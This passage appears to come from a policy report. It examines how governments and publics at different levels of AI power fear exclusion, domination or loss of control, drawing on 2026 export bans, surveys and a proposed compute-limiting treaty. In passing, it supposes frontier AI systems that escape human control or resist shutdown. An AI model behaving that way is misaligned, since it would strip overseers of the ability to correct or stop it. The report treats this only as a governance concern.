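Realists expect fear to depend on relative power, so governments at different levels of the order should worry about different things.

| Place in the order | Main worry that realism predicts | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China catching up | Guard the lead |
| China | An American lead becoming decisive | Balance, by building its own chips and finding partners |
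| Chip suppliers and other American allies | Exclusion, then domination by their own protector | Balance if they have the means, otherwise bandwagon |
| Russia | Domination, though nuclear weapons reduce the danger | Obstruct |
| Small and poor states | Exclusion and domination, with little power to prevent either | Bandwagon with whoever offers most |

Loss of control is not in the table because realism is a theory of rivalry between states. If a state's rank affects how much it worries about losing control at all, the leading state should worry most, since its labs are the most likely to build a system that escapes human control.

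Walt's balance of threat theory instead predicts that American allies will fear China more than the United States unless Washington starts to look aggressive towards them. President Trump has given them some reason for concern by threatening to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

### Allied reactions to the June ban

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic had given governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to its Mythos model less than two weeks before the June 2026 ban on foreign access. The ban treated those partners the same as Russia. When Washington first relaxed it for some American organisations, the exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). An Italian engineer at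 an American power company could therefore apparently use Mythos 5 before the Italian government could.

Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports how US allies reacted to the order. At the G7 summit that week, French president Emmanuel Macron said the order was a wake-up call about the dangers of AI, but called the limits a "bad thing" and the reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that any solution should not discriminate against partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that countries would be wrong not to diversify afterwards. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, wanted France to treat AI as part of its sovereignty, as it had treated nuclear power.

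These are mostly complaints about exclusion. The leaders accepted that a powerful model could be dangerous, but they objected to an American president deciding alone that their countries could not have it. Leicht thinks any leaders who took the episode as a message to them misread it, because the administration was dealing with a domestic cybersecurity problem and had not seriously considered its allies. Being overlooked may be worse for allies than deliberate pressure, because they have more to bargain with when the American government wants something from them.

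The worry predates the ban. *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI* (Wang, 2026) reports that the EU had presented its Technological Sovereignty Package about a week earlier, and that on 4 June Canada announced an AI strategy worth C$2.3 billion (US$1.6 billion), with a "sovereign AI foundation" as one of its pillars. The biggest American technology companies were on course to spend as much as Canada's whole strategy is worth on capital investment about every 18 hours. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) links middle powers' anxiety to cybersecurity, since a country without the best models may find its weaknesses after an attacker does.

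### Fear of domination

Countries that depend on foreign technology for defence have already seen its owners withdraw it. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes a Ukrainian attack on Russian warships in 2022 that failed when the sea drones lost their connection. Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service in the area, and Ukraine could not make him. In 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request, which made it harder for other governments to follow the war.

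A state with much better AI could do more than withhold a service. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht suggests that a dominant power might want a weaker country's land, a military base or a natural resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do little about it. Denmark has already faced such a demand, even without advanced AI. But it still has allies and an economy that the United States values, and the worry is that AI would make both matter less.

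Some writers worry about a less violent kind of domination. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on English text could gradually change how Latin American schools and media describe the region's history and politics, and could underrepresent Indigenous languages. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) gives the example of a medical system calibrated on American clinical data advising patients in Jordan. A government can partly fix these problems by adapting an open-weight model to local data. Cultural influence is therefore easier to resist than a drone fleet, but it affects people now, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is still hypothetical.

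### Loss of control gets weaker laws

Middle powers have written many rules about powerful AI models, but few that would stop a dangerous one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, guidance and strategies of 19 countries and the EU for risk assessments, model tests, prohibitions and duties to report serious incidents. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required companies to evaluate the models they developed.

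The prohibitions also address misuse of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait for harm before they can act. Waiting works better for fraud or fake images than for a system that resists shutdown. Almost all the official bodies that test models lack the power to act on what they find.

These governments may be worried even though their laws are weak. A government that hosts no frontier lab has little power over the companies building frontier AI, and might consider a strict law pointless. Kenya and Nigeria are nevertheless drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, though both rank far below Britain or France in AI resources. Schwab and colleagues also observe that much national AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, which for many governments is the more pressing problem. Judging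 by their laws and spending, most middle powers seem to worry more about being excluded from the benefits than about loss of control.

### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

A government can also hedge, meaning it keeps useful relations with both sides to avoid depending completely on either. Middle powers have talked a good deal about balancing in 2026 but mostly hedged.

Carney's speech at Davos in January urged middle powers to work together so that stronger states could not coerce them. The next month New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, which focused on spreading the benefits of AI and was the first global AI summit in the global south. ECFR used the occasion to argue against relying on a special relationship with either superpower, noting that the United States had used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. Hindustan Times published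 a similar argument from India that a group of middle powers could get better terms by threatening to switch to open-weight models or European chip designs.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published in the week of the summit, recommends bandwagoning more readily. It describes full alignment with one superpower as the most coherent choice for many middle powers, because Chatham House expects an aligned state to get guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This is close to the Vassal's Wager and has the same weakness, which is that nobody could enforce the guarantee.

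The table classifies what governments have actually done, including some moves from earlier in the report.

| Government | Response | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Call for middle powers to cooperate, a sovereign AI strategy, then reported support for an American-led coalition | Hedging |
| European Union | Sovereignty package, combined with requests for equal access to American models | Internal balancing and hedging |
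| Germany | Reported decision to give no military contracts to the American data company Palantir | Internal balancing, on a small scale |
| Britain | Aim of becoming an indispensable partner, with American labs expanding in London | Mostly bandwagoning |
| Taiwan | Companies' promise to invest $250 billion in American industry | Bandwagoning with the United States |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | American chips and protection, alongside ties with China and Russia | Hedging, leaning towards Washington |
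| Kazakhstan | Membership of both Washington's Pax Silica and Beijing's WAICO | Hedging |
| China | WAICO and a domestic chip industry | Balancing |

Pax Silica is an American initiative for secure AI supply chains, and WAICO is China's proposed world organisation for cooperation on AI. Kazakhstan's reasons for hedging were that it needs technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules. RUSI's *Middle Powers and the Illusion of a Post-America Middle East* questions how much freedom hedging gives the Gulf states. They have more room to act than they used to, but the war with Iran exposed how much they still depend on the United States.

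The labels depend partly on the theory. Judged by power alone, Taiwan bandwagons because it sides with the strongest state, but by Walt's account it balances because it sides with a distant power against a nearby one that threatens it. A government can also use several strategies at once. *US Economic Statecraft, Asian Economic Diplomacy* (Quah, 2026) describes how South Korea responded to American subsidies that discriminated against its electric cars. It sought a joint front with Japan and the EU, objected through official channels, and lobbied to use a loophole that would restore its market access. Quah would replace the categories of alignment and hedging with acquiescence, adaptation, aggregation (joining with others) and resistance. In those terms, Canada's new strategy is adaptation and Carney's Davos speech was an attempt at aggregation.

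Realism explains China and the weaker states fairly well. It explains the allies that control chokepoints less well. They could have retaliated for the June ban, but it led only to complaints and plans to diversify, not to an embargo on chips or machines. However, the ban lasted only 18 days, and these countries still need American protection.

Middle powers could also lose the option of hedging between the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that they can deal with both superpowers as long as both mainly want to sell AI. If both decide to restrict access to their best systems for military reasons, each middle power will have to choose a patron and show that it can keep secrets. The hardest case is if Washington restricts access while Beijing sells cheaply, because a country that chose the cheaper Chinese systems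 might later need the better American ones.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and co-authors reduce the problem for middle powers to two variables: how fast the best models improve, and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. These give four scenarios. The table pairs each scenario's name with the combination it seems to describe and adds an invented calculation. The calculation assumes that a small gap is three months and a large one is twelve, and that capability doubles every twelve months if progress is slow and every three if it is fast.

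| Scenario | Progress | Gap | Best model compared with the cheap one | What a low rank costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | 1.2 times as capable | Little, if the country puts AI to use |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | 2 times | A great deal if its firms and ministries adapt slowly |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | 2 times | The price of staying in the supplier's favour |
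| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | 16 times | Possibly its independence |

The two middle rows have the same ratio but call for different policies. In Transform or Die, a country can get good models and has to reorganise its economy around them quickly, whereas in Tiered Access it has time but needs permission.

In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds advanced systems that nobody else can easily copy. Computing power brings dramatic improvements, labs learn to block distillation, and export controls hold China back. The US government then has the incentive and the ability to restrict access. Allied governments might negotiate some access for their own agencies, but the public would get very little. These conditions are connected, since a method that depends on enormous computing power could both speed up progress and widen the gap between the leaders and everyone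 else.

Middle powers do not know which of these worlds they are heading for, so Winter-Levy and co-authors look for policies that work in most of them. They mainly recommend finding a chokepoint, which is useful in almost all of these worlds and most useful where AI is most dangerous to middle powers. This is good advice for a country with the right industries, but few countries can repeat Taiwan's investment in chips, which began in the early 1980s.

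The gap also depends on the task. ORF Middle East considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American ones. But in hacking tests, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models. A bank in Nairobi might already be in Adopt for Advantage while the Kenyan army is in something closer to Tiered Access. This helps explain why the June ban alarmed security officials more than it disrupted businesses.

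A government that underestimates the speed of AI progress will worry too little about the bottom row. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that most middle powers do underestimate it and could react erratically when they find out. How much a government worries now is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave later.

### What publics say

Two large cross-national surveys measure how people feel about AI in ordinary life, not who they think should control it. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries but not China. According to IT-Online, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 of the countries between January and April 2025, or about 1,200 per country, and ran two surveys in the United States of 3,605 and 5,023 adults.

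Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with only 16% in South Korea.

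Pew also asked people whether they trusted the EU, the U.S., China and their own country to regulate AI effectively. The figures below are medians from *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025) and *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025).

| Regulator | Trust it | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | – |
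| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

People distrust China more than the United States, even though the United States is stronger, which fits Walt's view that intentions matter as well as power. They trust the EU most, although it is far behind both in AI, perhaps because they associate it with regulation rather than with building anything dangerous. But people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States, according to The National (2025). In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did.

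Trust in a regulator is only indirect evidence of whether people fear domination. Someone could fear Beijing precisely because they expect it to control its companies effectively. Pew also finished these interviews a year before the June ban, so they cannot show how the ban affected America's reputation.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) is more recent and covers 32 countries. Ipsos asked people whether products and services that use AI make them excited or nervous, and whether these have more benefits than drawbacks. About as many people said they were excited as said they were nervous, and many said both. On average, people in Asia and Latin America were more positive, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In a 2024 Ipsos survey that included the two top-ranked countries, 83% of respondents in China thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared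 with 39% in the United States.

Pew and Ipsos seem to disagree about Brazil, which is among the most concerned countries in Pew's survey but is in a region that Ipsos found optimistic. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups of people. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and some other countries are more urban and educated than the general population. Pew found that people who have less education or use the internet less often are more likely to be concerned, so Ipsos probably overstates optimism in these countries somewhat.

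American polls from autumn 2026 bear more directly on loss of control. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither question has a close equivalent in the Pew and Ipsos results above, so these surveys don't show whether Americans fear loss of control more than other people do.

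### Whether rank predicts worry

A country's rank in AI predicts its government's worries moderately well and its public's worries badly. Americans are among the most anxious about AI, although their country leads. The Chinese, whose country ranks second, are among the most optimistic. South Koreans, whose country makes a vital part of AI chips, are much calmer than Greeks and Brazilians, whose countries have little to do with building AI.

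One reason is that people answering these surveys are probably thinking about their jobs, their children and what they see online, and a national lead in AI does not protect an American accountant from automation. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that excitement about AI in its 2025 survey seemed tied to people's economic outlook. This fits much of Southeast Asia, where many people have seen new technology arrive with higher incomes. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, according to Stanford HAI. They seem to find this less alarming than Europeans do.

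Trust in government may matter too. Greeks had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI of any public in Pew's 25-country survey, and they were also among the most concerned about AI. In the United States, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted their government to regulate AI, which suggests that many people answer partly according to who is in power. But trust cannot be the whole explanation, since majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast.

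Age doesn't fully explain the differences between countries. Older adults are more concerned than younger ones, which could help explain the high concern in Italy and Greece, but South Korea is also ageing quickly and has some of the lowest concern. Americans may worry more because they hear more about the dangers, since most of the AI companies, whistleblowers and political fights are in their country. If so, worry elsewhere could rise quickly once people get the same news.

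Governments and their citizens can also want opposite things. The Trump administration has rejected slowing AI development, while most Americans think it is moving too fast. The EU wants to become a global leader in AI, although about half of Italians and Greeks are mainly concerned about its spread. A government worried about exclusion tries to get more AI sooner, which doesn't address its citizens' worries about losing control of it.

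### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty aimed mainly at preventing loss of control of AI. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. Other states with significant power, or specific leverage over AI development, might join later, but the Council would stay small so that it could act quickly.

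The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model. Members would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its nominal speed would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would let developers do more with the same computing power.

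The proposal needs the lower-ranked states because a halt by the leaders alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause, and that if China stopped too, the next country would probably take a couple of years. They expect most states to join once those governments understand the danger. The treaty would offer those states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects.

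For a state with no chance of building advanced AI, this is in some ways a very good deal, because the state would only give up a race it was going to lose anyway. The deal would remove the danger that a rival or protector gains a decisive lead, reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and keep today's AI available.

States with some AI industry would lose more. Mistral trained its latest model on the equivalent of about 9,500 H100s, which could reach the upper limit in about three days. France would therefore have to stop its only ambitious lab from training competitive models, while American companies could presumably keep running systems they had trained before the ban. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divided states that already had the bomb from states that promised not to get it, and many of the states that made that promise still resent the division. Taiwan, South Korea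 and the Netherlands would probably sell fewer chips and chipmaking machines.

Lower-ranked states would also have to trust the Council. Washington and Beijing could raise the limits for themselves, use inspections to collect commercial secrets, or agree to end the halt when it suited them both. The proposal's supporters acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse but think racing is more dangerous. The treaty described earlier, which a group of middle powers could start without the superpowers, would give them more say, but it would have much less power over the labs closest to superintelligence.

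Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and they list losing the American technological lead as one of its drawbacks. If governments became willing to negotiate, the chip suppliers would be in the best position to ask for Council seats, because inspectors would need their records to trace new chips. They would do well to ask before signing, since a treaty that shrank the market for AI chips would also reduce their leverage.
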